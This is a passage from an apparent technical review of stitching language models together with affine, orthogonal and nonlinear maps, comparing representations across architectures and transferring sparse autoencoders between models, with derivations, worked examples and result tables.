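Other studies do find a correspondence by depth. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models and recorded, for each text and layer, the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. For one example text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Across all pairs of models, layers at the same relative depth tended to agree most.

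*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found the same pattern between Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model. Like RWKV, state-space models summarize earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Because Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could compare the neighbors of individual tokens, which overlapped strongly at corresponding depths.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also give a reason to distrust low CKA scores between architectures. In Transformers, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variance, while Mamba spreads its variance much more evenly. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so two models can score low mainly because of this one direction. In Jamba2, which mixes both kinds of layer, the dominant direction became stronger after each attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that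 followed. After rescaling the vectors to remove this effect, they still found low similarity on general web text, but much higher similarity among sentences that state the same kind of fact, such as people's occupations.

These findings are compatible with the linear fits. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so later vectors still contain much of what earlier layers wrote, and a linear map can amplify the small parts. Nearest neighbors depend on which parts are large, and that changes from layer to layer. Nobody has applied the neighbor test to the RWKV and Pythia models joined here. Joining them at layers with different numbers and checking whether accuracy drops would be more informative.

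### Other attempts to join architectures

Kotama and colleagues know of no earlier work that connected a Transformer and a recurrent model at a single point, kept both frozen and tested the result as a language model. The closest alternatives either train the models further or never run a joined language model.

*Pretrained Hybrids with MAD Skills* (2024) introduces Manticore, a method that runs blocks of pretrained models with different architectures side by side. Small projection layers convert the blocks' outputs to a common form, and learned weights mix them. Manticore fine-tunes its hybrids of Transformers and Mamba as a whole, so their performance doesn't show whether the original weights were compatible. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) convert a single Transformer into an RWKV-type model by replacing its attention and training it on 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005%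 of the number used to train the original. The quality stays close to the original's, but the result is one retrained model, whereas stitching joins two frozen ones.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) transfers internal vectors between frozen networks, including small recurrent networks and two-layer Transformers. For each network, the method learns a rotation that separates the information the network's behavior depends on from the rest. It then swaps that information between networks and checks whether the output changes as expected. The main experiments use counting tasks, such as producing as many response tokens as there were items in the input. They test whether two networks represent a quantity in the same way, and don't require a joined model to predict ordinary text.

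There is also indirect evidence that Mamba could be joined to a Transformer. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used SAEs to compare the two architectures and found that most features were similar. It also found similar induction circuits, which continue a pattern by looking up how it continued earlier in the text.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, came closer to a stitch by fitting least-squares maps between Mamba-1.4B and four Transformers. They averaged each model's final-layer vectors over a short text, converted the average with a map, and checked whether the nearest of the other model's vectors for 32 candidate texts came from the same text. It did 70 to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, and the best map connected Mamba with SmolLM2, a Transformer. This is an easy test, since a converted vector can be far from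 the right one and still be closer to it than to the 31 others. They also fitted each map on only 128 texts.

In the nearest-neighbor comparison, Mamba agreed less with the Transformers at the final layer than the Transformers did with each other. This gap almost disappeared three quarters of the way through the models, although all five agreed less with one another there than at the final layer. A depth of about 75% would therefore be a reasonable place to try a stitch between Mamba and a Transformer.

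## Would an orthogonal or nonlinear map do better?

An orthogonal map can only rotate and reflect, so a good fit is stronger evidence that two models store information alike than a good affine fit is. Between language models, a rotation recovers most of what an affine map does. A nonlinear map, such as a small neural network, can also bend the space. It usually explains somewhat more variance, but a good fit is weaker evidence of similarity, and it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from nonlinearity.

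### Four kinds of map

The table lists the kinds of map from least to most flexible, for two models with a width of 4,096. The parameter counts exclude the offset.

| Map | Numbers to fit | What it preserves | What a good fit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 8.4 million | Lengths, angles and distances | Both models arrange their vectors in the same shape and at the same scale |
| Scaled orthogonal | One more | Angles and ratios of distances | Both models arrange their vectors in the same shape |
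| Affine | 16.8 million | Straight and parallel lines | Weighted sums of the front model's coordinates give the back model's |
| Neural network (NinaXander's adapter, one direction) | 134 million | Nothing in particular | The front model's vectors contain the information in some form |

An orthogonal matrix has about half as many free numbers as a general one because its rows must be perpendicular and have length one. The Llama and Gemma vectors that Sadeghi and Becker measured differ in variance by a factor of several hundred thousand, so an orthogonal map between them also needs a scaling factor.

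Each kind of map can reproduce the ones above it, provided the network includes a linear path. A more flexible map can therefore always match or lower the squared error on the text used for fitting, so finding out whether the extra flexibility helps requires testing on new text.

Nonlinear maps have another drawback for interpretability. A steering vector has a single counterpart in the other model under an affine map, but under a nonlinear map its effect generally depends on the activation it is added to. For example, if a map squares a coordinate, adding 1 to a value of 0 changes the output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of 3 changes it by 7.

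### Fitting a rotation

Finding the best orthogonal map is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits the solution to Schönemann, who published it in 1966. As before, let *X* and *Y* be the tables of front and back vectors after subtracting each column's average. The goal is to find the orthogonal matrix *Q* that minimizes ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖². The derivation follows *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019):

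1. The error equals ‖*XQ*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*Q*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Y*), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating vectors doesn't change their lengths, so ‖*XQ*‖² = ‖*X*‖² and only the last term depends on *Q*. The best *Q* is the one that makes this trace as large as possible.
2. A singular value decomposition splits *X*ᵀ*Y* into *UΣV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *Σ* is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on that are never negative.
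3. The trace is then σ₁*z*₁₁ + σ₂*z*₂₂ + …, where the *z* are the diagonal entries of *Z* = *V*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*U*. *Z* is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is largest when *Z* is the identity matrix, which gives *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

The offset is *ȳ* − *x̄Q*, as for an affine map. To allow scaling, one multiplies *Q* by the sum of the σ divided by ‖*X*‖².

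For example, suppose the front vectors are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the matching back vectors are (0, 2), (0, −2), (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The back vectors are the front vectors turned by ninety degrees, with the second property three times as large. *X*ᵀ*Y* has the rows (0, 8) and (−6, 0), so the singular values are 8 and 6, and *Q* has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This *Q* is the ninety-degree turn, so it converts (2, 0) correctly but sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0) instead of (−3, 0).

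The total squared error is 8, compared with a total variation of 26 in the back vectors, so R² is 0.69. The best scaling factor, 14/10 = 1.4, raises R² to 0.75 but overshoots on the first property and undershoots on the second. An affine map whose matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−3, 0) fits all four points exactly.

R² also penalizes rotations when two models are only loosely related. Suppose a coordinate in each model has variance one and the two correlate at 0.3. Least squares multiplies by 0.3 and explains 9% of the variance. A rotation has to multiply by 1, which gives an R² of −0.4. But the rotation's output varies as much as the real vectors do, and later layers may handle that better than values shrunk toward the mean.

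### When the widths differ

The Procrustes formula gives a usable map even when the two models have different widths, although *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths among the method's requirements. Equal widths are necessary only for a true rotation. When the widths differ, *X*ᵀ*Y* is rectangular, and the map uses only as many columns of *U* and *V* as the narrower model has coordinates.

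From GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, the map would place the 768-dimensional space inside the 1,024-dimensional one without changing any length or angle. Its rank would be at most 768, the same limit as for an affine upward stitch. In the opposite direction, the map keeps the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 medium that best match GPT-2 small, rotates them into place and drops the rest. How much a vector shrinks depends on which dimensions the map drops, so the first step of the derivation fails. *UV*ᵀ still gives the largest trace, but not necessarily the smallest error.

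An orthogonal map also simplifies round trips, because its transpose undoes it exactly if the two models have the same width or the map goes from the narrower model to the wider one. Chen and colleagues' affine maps needed an extra penalty to come close to this.

### Reading and writing directions

A probe takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, while a steering vector is added to the stream. These two kinds of direction need different conversions under an affine map.

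The affine map *P* from the example has rows (0, 1) and (−3, 0). If the direction (1, 1) is a steering vector, its counterpart is (1, 1)*P* = (−3, 1), because adding (1, 1) before the map has the same effect as adding (−3, 1) after it.

Used as a probe, (1, 1) gives the front vector (2, 1) a score of 3. The map turns that vector into (−3, 2), and the converted probe should still give it a score of 3. The steering vector's counterpart, (−3, 1), gives (−3)·(−3) + 1·2 = 11. The correct probe is (−1/3, 1), which gives 1 + 2 = 3. It is the direction multiplied by the inverse of *P* instead of by *P*, and it points about 53 degrees away from (−3, 1).

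An orthogonal map's inverse is its transpose, so the rules for converting probes and steering vectors give the same direction. If the map also scales by a constant, the results differ only in length. With any other invertible map, the two rules give different directions for at least some vectors. When the models' widths differ, the map has no inverse, which is one reason Chen and colleagues needed maps in both directions. They convert an SAE's encoder directions with the downward matrix and its decoder directions with the upward one.

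### Rotations and affine maps between language models

In translation research, Mikolov and colleagues linked the word vectors of different languages with a linear map in 2013, and Xing and colleagues restricted such a map to a rotation in 2015. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Csiszárik and colleagues found that an orthogonal map was as accurate as a general linear one in the later layers of image networks with different random starts.

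In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted orthogonal and nonlinear maps to the same 56 ordered pairs of language models. The 17 models come from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), and each pair consists of two models of similar size from different families.

Most of their maps convert one vector per word, not the residual stream at every token position. A word's vector is the direction at a given layer that, on average over many texts, most raises the word's score in the output. To compute it, they averaged the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the layer's residual stream, then combined the average with the word's unembedding vector. Every word was a single token in all five tokenizers, which avoids the token alignment problem.

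They fitted the maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. For each test word, they added the converted vector to the receiving model's residual stream and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They then compared these side effects with those of the receiving model's own vector for the word. A push toward "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The scores are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that both vectors order the side effects identically:

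| Converted vectors | Rotation | Ridge regression | Rotation after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word directions, 53% of depth | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Word directions, 87% of depth | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average residual-stream vectors for words | 0.81 | 0.89 | not reported |

Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs scored zero or below. The rotation fitted on the correct pairs therefore recovers about 92% of the ridge map's score, with about half as many free parameters.

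Which map does better depends on what the test measures. The rotation was better at raising the chosen word itself. At 53% of depth, it made the word the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for ridge regression and 98.2% for the model's own vector. A separate test converted word directions into the image-processing layers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. At the same steering strength, ridge regression more often changed which object the model named (85% to 72%). At the strength suited to each map, the rotation led slightly (87% to 84%).

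The whitened version rescales each model's vectors to vary about equally in all directions before fitting the rotation, then reverses the rescaling on the receiving side. In the two-dimensional example, this reproduces the affine map exactly. Murphy and Brostow conclude that ridge regression gains from stretching individual axes and not from shear, which slants axes toward one another. Their test can't distinguish stretching from shear, because if the back vectors were any invertible linear transformation of the front vectors, including a shear, the whitened vectors would still differ only by a rotation. The result does show that a rotation and each model's own variances are enough to nearly match ridge regression.

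These scores don't show how a rotation would affect next-token loss. Murphy and Brostow also rescaled every converted vector to suit the receiving model, so their map was in effect a scaled rotation. A stitch has to convert every token position, where a few directions with very large variance could hurt a rotation more. Kotama and colleagues found a CKA score of 0.05 between RWKV and Pythia layers with the same number. CKA is 1 only if a scaled rotation relates the two sets of vectors, so such a low score suggests that a rotation would fit that pair poorly, although an affine map explains about half the variance.

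### Why a rotation comes close

If a model only read from and wrote to its residual stream with matrices, one could stretch the stream in any way and adjust the matrices to compensate, so the angles between its vectors would be arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow point out that normalization prevents this. Modern language models divide the residual stream vector by its length (or do something very similar) before each part of a layer reads it.

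For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. The next matrix can halve the first coordinate again, but the two vectors have by then been divided by different lengths, and no fixed matrix can correct that. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling avoid the problem. (One common kind of normalization also allows a shift that doesn't affect the argument.)

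This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar ones. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalization in a small image model with a different operation, a rotation recovered as much of the ridge map's effect as before. They suggest, but don't test, the explanation that models trained on different views of the same world learn the same relations among concepts.

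### NinaXander with an affine map

Kotama and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on nonlinearity, because they replaced their adapter with affine maps and ran the joined models. They first compared R² at five layers, fitting each affine map on 50,400 token positions and testing both methods on another 50,400:

| Direction | Affine map | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV into Pythia | 0.487 | 0.558 |
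| Pythia into RWKV | 0.535 | 0.576 |

Part of this gap probably comes from limited data. Each output coordinate of an affine map depends on 4,097 fitted numbers, with only about 12 positions to fit each one. The standard formula for ordinary least squares suggests that unlimited data would raise the affine scores to roughly 0.53 and 0.57, closing more than half of the gap in one direction and nearly all of it in the other. This estimate is rough because Kotama and colleagues used a light ridge penalty and neighboring tokens aren't independent. The adapter's scores may also be slightly too high, since text used to choose its final version overlaps with the test text.

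The difference in accuracy on the science questions depends much more on direction. The table gives percentages on ARC-Easy and SciQ:

| Front layers | RWKV into Pythia, adapter | RWKV into Pythia, affine | Pythia into RWKV, adapter | Pythia into RWKV, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 / 70.9 | 41.9 / 47.5 | 62.2 / 69.2 | 60.2 / 69.6 |
| 9 | 59.0 / 67.7 | 43.1 / 49.1 | 57.3 / 64.6 | 56.0 / 68.0 |
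| 17 | 48.6 / 54.5 | 34.8 / 35.9 | 57.5 / 68.0 | 57.5 / 69.6 |
| 25 | 47.0 / 51.1 | 39.4 / 42.7 | 59.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 68.2 |

With RWKV first, the affine map does 8 to 23 percentage points worse than the adapter. With Pythia first, the results range from the adapter doing 2.0 points better to the affine map doing 3.4 points better. If the two architectures needed a nonlinear map to exchange information, the affine map should fail in both directions. The cause of the asymmetry is unknown. Kotama and colleagues don't attribute the difference to nonlinearity, because they fitted the affine maps on about 40,000 positions and the adapter on about 232,000, with a different objective.

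On Wikipedia text, the affine map does better than the adapter when Pythia runs the first five layers, with a perplexity of 21.7 compared with 45.0, a difference of 0.73 nats. RWKV alone has a perplexity of 11.3. The affine map had an advantage in this comparison, because Kotama and colleagues refitted it on Wikipedia text and trained the adapter only on instructions. But when RWKV runs the first layers, the affine map is no better than the adapter at any joint, despite the same advantage.

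### Removing the nonlinear part

Kotama and colleagues also switched off the nonlinear blocks in the trained adapter. Average R² fell from 0.56 to −0.41 for RWKV into Pythia, and from 0.58 to −0.30 in the other direction. Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons, by 11 to 40 points.

This doesn't show that nonlinearity is needed. The adapter's matrices and nonlinear blocks were trained together, so the matrices didn't have to work alone. Suppose the correct conversion is to multiply by 3, and training produces a matrix that multiplies by 7 and a second block that subtracts 4 times the input. Together they give the correct output. Removing the second block leaves 7 times the input and an R² of −0.78, even though the relation is linear.

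Two other results fit the explanation that the parts of the adapter learned to balance each other. An affine map fitted to imitate the adapter reproduces 87 to 88% of the variance in its output, so most of what the adapter does is affine. Running the nonlinear blocks at a quarter of their strength also gave an even lower R² than removing them, −0.75 for RWKV into Pythia. A fair test would train an adapter without nonlinear blocks from the start, on the same data and with the same objective, but Kotama and colleagues didn't do this.

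### Other comparisons with nonlinear maps

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* compares linear and nonlinear maps between seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with layers paired at the same relative depth in both cases. For models of comparable size, a separate linear regression for each pair of layers scores 0.541 on a nearest-neighbor retrieval test, while one trained map with a nonlinear block scores 0.727. The gain is smaller when mapping from smaller models to bigger ones, where the score rises from 0.627 to 0.686.

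The nonlinear map also learns from many times more vectors than the linear regressions do, because it shares its parameters across all layers. The training set has 1,030 conversations, and each prompt supplies only the vector of its last token, so a regression for one pair of layers has fewer examples than input coordinates (about 1,500 to 4,100 in these models). A linear map that also shared its parameters across layers might close much of the gap.

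Ognev and colleagues' shared feature dictionary also did better than affine maps, though with a slight built-in advantage.

*BridgeKV* tests five designs for its attention-cache maps from Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 1B, scored on NarrativeQA:

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear map | 64.38 |
| Small neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 64.83 |
| Convolution over neighboring tokens | 63.86 |
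| Narrow nonlinear bottleneck | 63.37 |
| Linear map plus nonlinear correction | 66.99 |

Replacing the linear map with a small neural network gains less than half a point, and the bottleneck design scores below the linear map because it overfits early in training. The best design keeps a linear map, initialized with a least-squares fit, and adds a nonlinear branch whose contribution starts at one thousandth and grows during training. *BridgeKV* describes linear maps as degrading sharply, but the gap in its table is 2.6 points, and each design has only one score, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance.

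The *BridgeKV* maps also differ from a stitch fitted by direct matching in that they are trained to make the small model predict what the large one would. A nonlinear branch can therefore improve the score by doing some of the small model's computation for it. This is useful for a system that has to answer questions quickly, but the extra 2.6 points are weak evidence about whether the two models store information in the same way.

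## Can a sparse autoencoder be moved to another model?

With an affine stitch, a researcher can convert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model into an SAE for another by multiplying a few matrices. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the converted SAEs were much worse than the originals, but they were a good starting point for training new SAEs on the larger of the two models.

### Deriving the transferred SAE

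Let *x* be a residual stream vector of the small model, written as a row. The SAE's feature values and its output are:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*xE* + *e*)

SAE(*x*) = *f*(*x*)*D* + *d*

Each column of the encoder matrix *E* is the direction the SAE uses to detect one feature, and the matching row of the decoder matrix *D* is the direction that feature adds to the output. The offsets are *e* and *d*. The function σ sets most feature values to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps only the *k* largest values, and in a JumpReLU SAE it keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Chen and colleagues used published SAEs for Pythia-70m (TopK) and Gemma-2-2B (JumpReLU), and trained their own TopK SAEs for GPT-2.

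To apply this SAE to a vector *h* of the large model, one maps *h* down, runs the SAE and maps the result back up:

SAE(*hP*↓ + *b*↓)*P*↑ + *b*↑

Writing out the SAE gives

(σ((*hP*↓ + *b*↓)*E* + *e*)*D* + *d*)*P*↑ + *b*↑

and multiplying out the brackets gives

σ(*h*(*P*↓*E*) + (*b*↓*E* + *e*))(*DP*↑) + (*dP*↑ + *b*↑)

This is also an SAE, but its inputs and outputs are vectors of the large model. Its encoder is *P*↓*E* with offset *b*↓*E* + *e*, and its decoder is *DP*↑ with offset *dP*↑ + *b*↑. It has the same σ and the same number of features as the original.

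The three steps merge into one SAE because σ is their only nonlinear operation. A nonlinear stitch or normalization would prevent the merge. The published TopK SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each vector before encoding it, but Chen and colleagues had fitted their stitches on unscaled vectors, so they trained new GPT-2 SAEs.

### A small example

Suppose the small model has width one and its SAE has two features, one for how far a value lies above 5 and one for how far it lies below 5. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so for *x* = 7 the feature values are σ(7 − 5) = 2 and σ(5 − 7) = 0. The output is 2 + 5 = 7, so the SAE makes no error.

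The large model has width two. The downward map averages the two coordinates and adds 1. The upward map subtracts 1 and writes the result into both coordinates. The formulas then give:

| Part | Small model's SAE | Transferred SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | (1, −1) | rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |
| Encoder offset | (−5, 5) | (−4, 4) |
| Decoder | rows 1 and −1 | rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| Decoder offset | 5 | (4, 4) |

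For the large model's vector (8, 4), the three separate steps give 7, then 7, then (6, 6). The transferred SAE produces the same output directly. Its encoder and offset give (2, −2), σ turns this into (2, 0), and the decoder gives (2, 2) + (4, 4) = (6, 6).

The output should have been (8, 4). Both decoder rows lie on the diagonal, so no combination of features can make the two coordinates differ, and the inputs (8, 4), (6, 6) and (12, 0) all produce the same output. The rank of the upward stitch limits a transferred Pythia SAE in the same way, so it can read and write along at most 512 of Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions, however many features it has.

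### How well does it work without further training?

Chen and colleagues tested each original SAE on the small model and its transferred version on the large one. Added loss is the increase in next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the model's own vector:

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
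| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs leave two to three and a half times as much variance unexplained. With the transferred SAE in place, Pythia-160m's loss rises to about 5.30 nats, far above Pythia-70m's own loss. Chen and colleagues describe the transferred SAEs as better than random but certainly worse than SAEs fully trained on the larger model. The table has no results for fully trained SAEs, so it doesn't show how much worse the transferred ones are.

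The transferred SAEs are about as sparse as the originals. This is guaranteed for the TopK SAEs, which always keep 16 features for Pythia and 32 for GPT-2. The number of active features can vary in Gemma's SAE, but its average hardly changed (77.2 before the transfer, 74.7 after).

Chen and colleagues give the rank limit as a partial explanation for the poor results. Their round-trip losses suggest that it is a small part for two of the three pairs. If the small model's SAE rebuilt every vector perfectly, the transferred SAE would do exactly what a round trip from the larger model does, and the loss added by that round trip is roughly the most that the rank limit can cost:

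| Pair | Round trip alone | Original SAE in the small model | Sum | Transferred SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The round trip accounts for about 35% of the added loss for Gemma but only 7% for Pythia and 4% for GPT-2. For Gemma, the two separate increases in loss nearly add up to the total. For GPT-2, the transferred SAE increases loss by eight times their sum. Losses need not add up, so this is only a rough comparison, but something else must be making the Pythia and GPT-2 transfers worse.

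There are two plausible causes. The SAE receives mapped-down vectors, which differ from those it learned to rebuild. The SAE's errors may also be harmless in the small model but, once mapped up, fall in directions that the large model's later layers use heavily. Measuring how well the SAE rebuilds the mapped-down vectors, before its output is mapped back up, would distinguish these causes.

### Starting a new SAE from a transferred one

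An SAE normally starts training from random weights. Chen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 to 65,536 features on Pythia-160m, some from random weights and some from the transferred SAE. They counted the FLOPs each run needed to reach a given explained variance, including the FLOPs for the stitch in runs that used it. At about 90% explained variance, runs that started from the transferred SAE needed 30 to 50% fewer FLOPs. Starting from the transferred SAE also helped on GPT-2 medium. They didn't try it on the Gemma pair, so the reduction is untested on models with billions of parameters.

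Their explanation is that the new SAE doesn't have to relearn features that the two models share. In support, they found that feature directions turned less during training from a transferred start than from a random one. This is weak evidence, because a random direction nearly always has to turn a long way, and features can also stay near a poor starting point. There is also no single correct set of directions to end up near. Ognev and colleagues point out that separately trained SAEs disagree on most features even when only the random seed differs.

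Starting from a transferred SAE saves no compute for small dictionaries, because the stitch takes the same amount whatever the SAE's size. The stitch adds about 1% to the compute of a full training run with 32,000 features, about 9% with 4,096 features, and a larger share if the run stops early.

Initializing an SAE with transferred weights also carries over dead features, which never activate. TopK training updates only the features with the largest activations, so a feature that is never among them stays dead. SAE training usually includes an extra loss term that revives such features, but Chen and colleagues left it out because it made the FLOPs harder to count. As a result, their larger SAEs on the small model had more dead features. The new SAEs inherited many of these and ended up with more dead features than SAEs trained from random weights. Restoring the extra term might solve this,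 but they didn't test it.

### When does the transfer save compute?

The saving of 30 to 50% assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Training that SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about two thirds of the cost of the large one. The table applies the measured saving to the price of a full run, which is a simplification, since Chen and colleagues measured it at fixed levels of explained variance:

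| What the researcher needs | From scratch, 10¹⁷ FLOPs | With transfer, 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Large SAE, small one already exists | 1.20 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Large SAE only, no small one exists | 1.20 | 1.42 to 1.66 |
| Both SAEs | 2.02 | 1.42 to 1.66 |

Training a small model's SAE only to transfer it to a large model takes 18 to 38% more compute than training the large model's SAE directly. If a laboratory wants SAEs for both models anyway, transfer saves 18 to 30% of the total compute. Chen and colleagues had this second case in mind, since developers such as Google have released SAEs for several sizes of the same model.

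For a fixed number of features, the compute needed to train an SAE grows in proportion to the model's width. Training an SAE on a smaller model just to transfer it therefore reduces total compute only if the fraction saved on the large model's SAE is larger than the ratio of the small model's width to the large model's. Pythia-70m is 67% as wide as Pythia-160m, so even a 50% saving isn't enough. It would be enough for a model less than half as wide, but that model's vectors would cover a smaller part of the large model's space, which would probably reduce the saving.

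The advantage also seems to shrink in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error *L* as a function of the FLOPs spent, *C*, using the formula *L* = *AC*^(−β). A larger β means that the error falls faster with more compute:

| SAEs trained on | *A*, random start | β, random start | *A*, transferred start | β, transferred start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 41.2 | 0.16 | 18.5 | 0.14 |
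| GPT-2 medium | 42.3 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

In both models the transferred start has the smaller exponent, so the runs from random weights catch up. For Pythia-160m, the fitted curves imply that a transferred start needs 54% less compute to match the error a random start reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 37% less at 10¹⁶ and 12% less at 10¹⁷. The 37% figure agrees with the measured savings, but none of the three is precise, because a change of 0.01 in either exponent shifts the result by roughly a factor of ten in compute and the published exponents have only two decimal places.

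The formula also leaves out the error that training cannot remove, because Chen and colleagues had too few long runs to estimate it. If both kinds of run approach the same minimum error, the run that is further along flattens first, and its fitted exponent is smaller. The exponents are therefore consistent with transfer giving a limited head start. This head start matters most when compute is scarce and least when a laboratory trains each SAE until it stops improving.

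### Reusing an SAE without any map

Before anyone transferred SAEs through a stitch, researchers tested whether an SAE trained on a base model still works on a chat model fine-tuned from it. They applied the SAE unchanged, which is equivalent to using the identity matrix with no offset as the stitch. This is possible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models have the same width and mostly the same coordinates.

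In tests from 2024, an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B added 0.10 nats of loss in the chat version, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat version. A small Qwen model gave similar results. The first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did not, and the weights of its base and chat versions differed unusually much.

These results exclude tokens with exceptionally long vectors, which make up less than 1% of tokens and are mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. Including them reduced the variance that the base SAE explained in the Mistral chat model from 61% to 32%. Training the SAE on another 5 million tokens raised explained variance to 65%, compared with 69% for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

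A follow-up post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested models tuned for a specific task. It again used one Mistral and one Gemma model and left out the tokens with the longest vectors:

| | Mistral-7B, tuned on mathematics | Gemma-2B, tuned on Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of base and tuned vectors (cosine) | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Added loss in the base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
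| Added loss in the tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance in the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Explained variance in the tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |

The SAE carried over almost perfectly to the tuned Mistral model but failed on the tuned Gemma model. The Gemma model had been tuned twice, first into a chat model and then on code, so the two cases differ in more than the original model. The similarity of the vectors was an early sign of the failure, and it takes much less compute to measure than added loss. But two models are too few to establish a similarity threshold, and both tests used the SAE's original training text, not mathematics or code.

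The two base models also show that explained variance is a poor guide to added loss. Gemma's SAE explains 97% of the variance and adds 0.51 nats of loss, while Mistral's explains only 68% and adds 0.15. Chen and colleagues measured their training savings by explained variance, so the savings could be larger or smaller if measured by added loss.

The post did not fit a stitch between the base and tuned Gemma models. Fitting one would show whether tuning moved the features to new directions, which an affine map could undo, or changed them more deeply.

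SAEs can also still work after pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing many of its weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAEs to pruned Gemma models. For Gemma 3 1B, removing half of the weights raised unexplained variance from 0.011 to 0.024 with Wanda, a method that considers both the weights and the inputs they multiply, and to 0.077 with removal of the smallest weights. Gemma 2 2B was more sensitive. Removing only 30% of its weights raised unexplained variance from 0.267 to 0.283 with Wanda and to 0.369 with removal by size.

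### Training one SAE for several models

Two studies from 2026 trained a single SAE for several models, which avoids converting it afterward. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has its own linear maps into and out of this space, and all models share two small nonlinear networks. They trained the space on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then trained one SAE on the shared vectors. To add a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, they fitted only its two linear maps and applied the SAE unchanged.

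The table gives the next-token loss that this SAE adds in each model, next to the loss added by an SAE of the same size trained on that model alone:

| Model | Shared SAE | Model's own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.128 |

The shared SAE adds two to six times as much loss as each model's own SAE. Relative to each model's own SAE, it does about as well on OLMo as on the models it was trained on. Kim and colleagues describe the results more favorably, saying the shared SAE is 94 to 99% as useful as the models' own. On their scale, 0% is the loss from replacing the vector with zeros, which adds 4.5 to 8.7 nats. That increase is so large that an SAE adding half a nat in Llama would still score 91%.

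Kim and colleagues also chose models that were likely to work. Before building the shared space, they fitted ridge regressions between Llama-3.2-3B and nine other models, and checked how often a converted vector was closest to the right one among 4,096 candidates. They included the four models that scored about 99% and rejected the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which scored below 5%, as incompatible.

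A low score on this test may not rule out a shared SAE, since Ognev and colleagues included the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in their shared dictionary with good results. They read its vectors at about 85% of its depth, compared with 50% in the other study, and gave each model its own trained encoder and decoder. Half of the training steps select the active features using all models together, and the other half use one randomly chosen model, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Used this way, it explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model.

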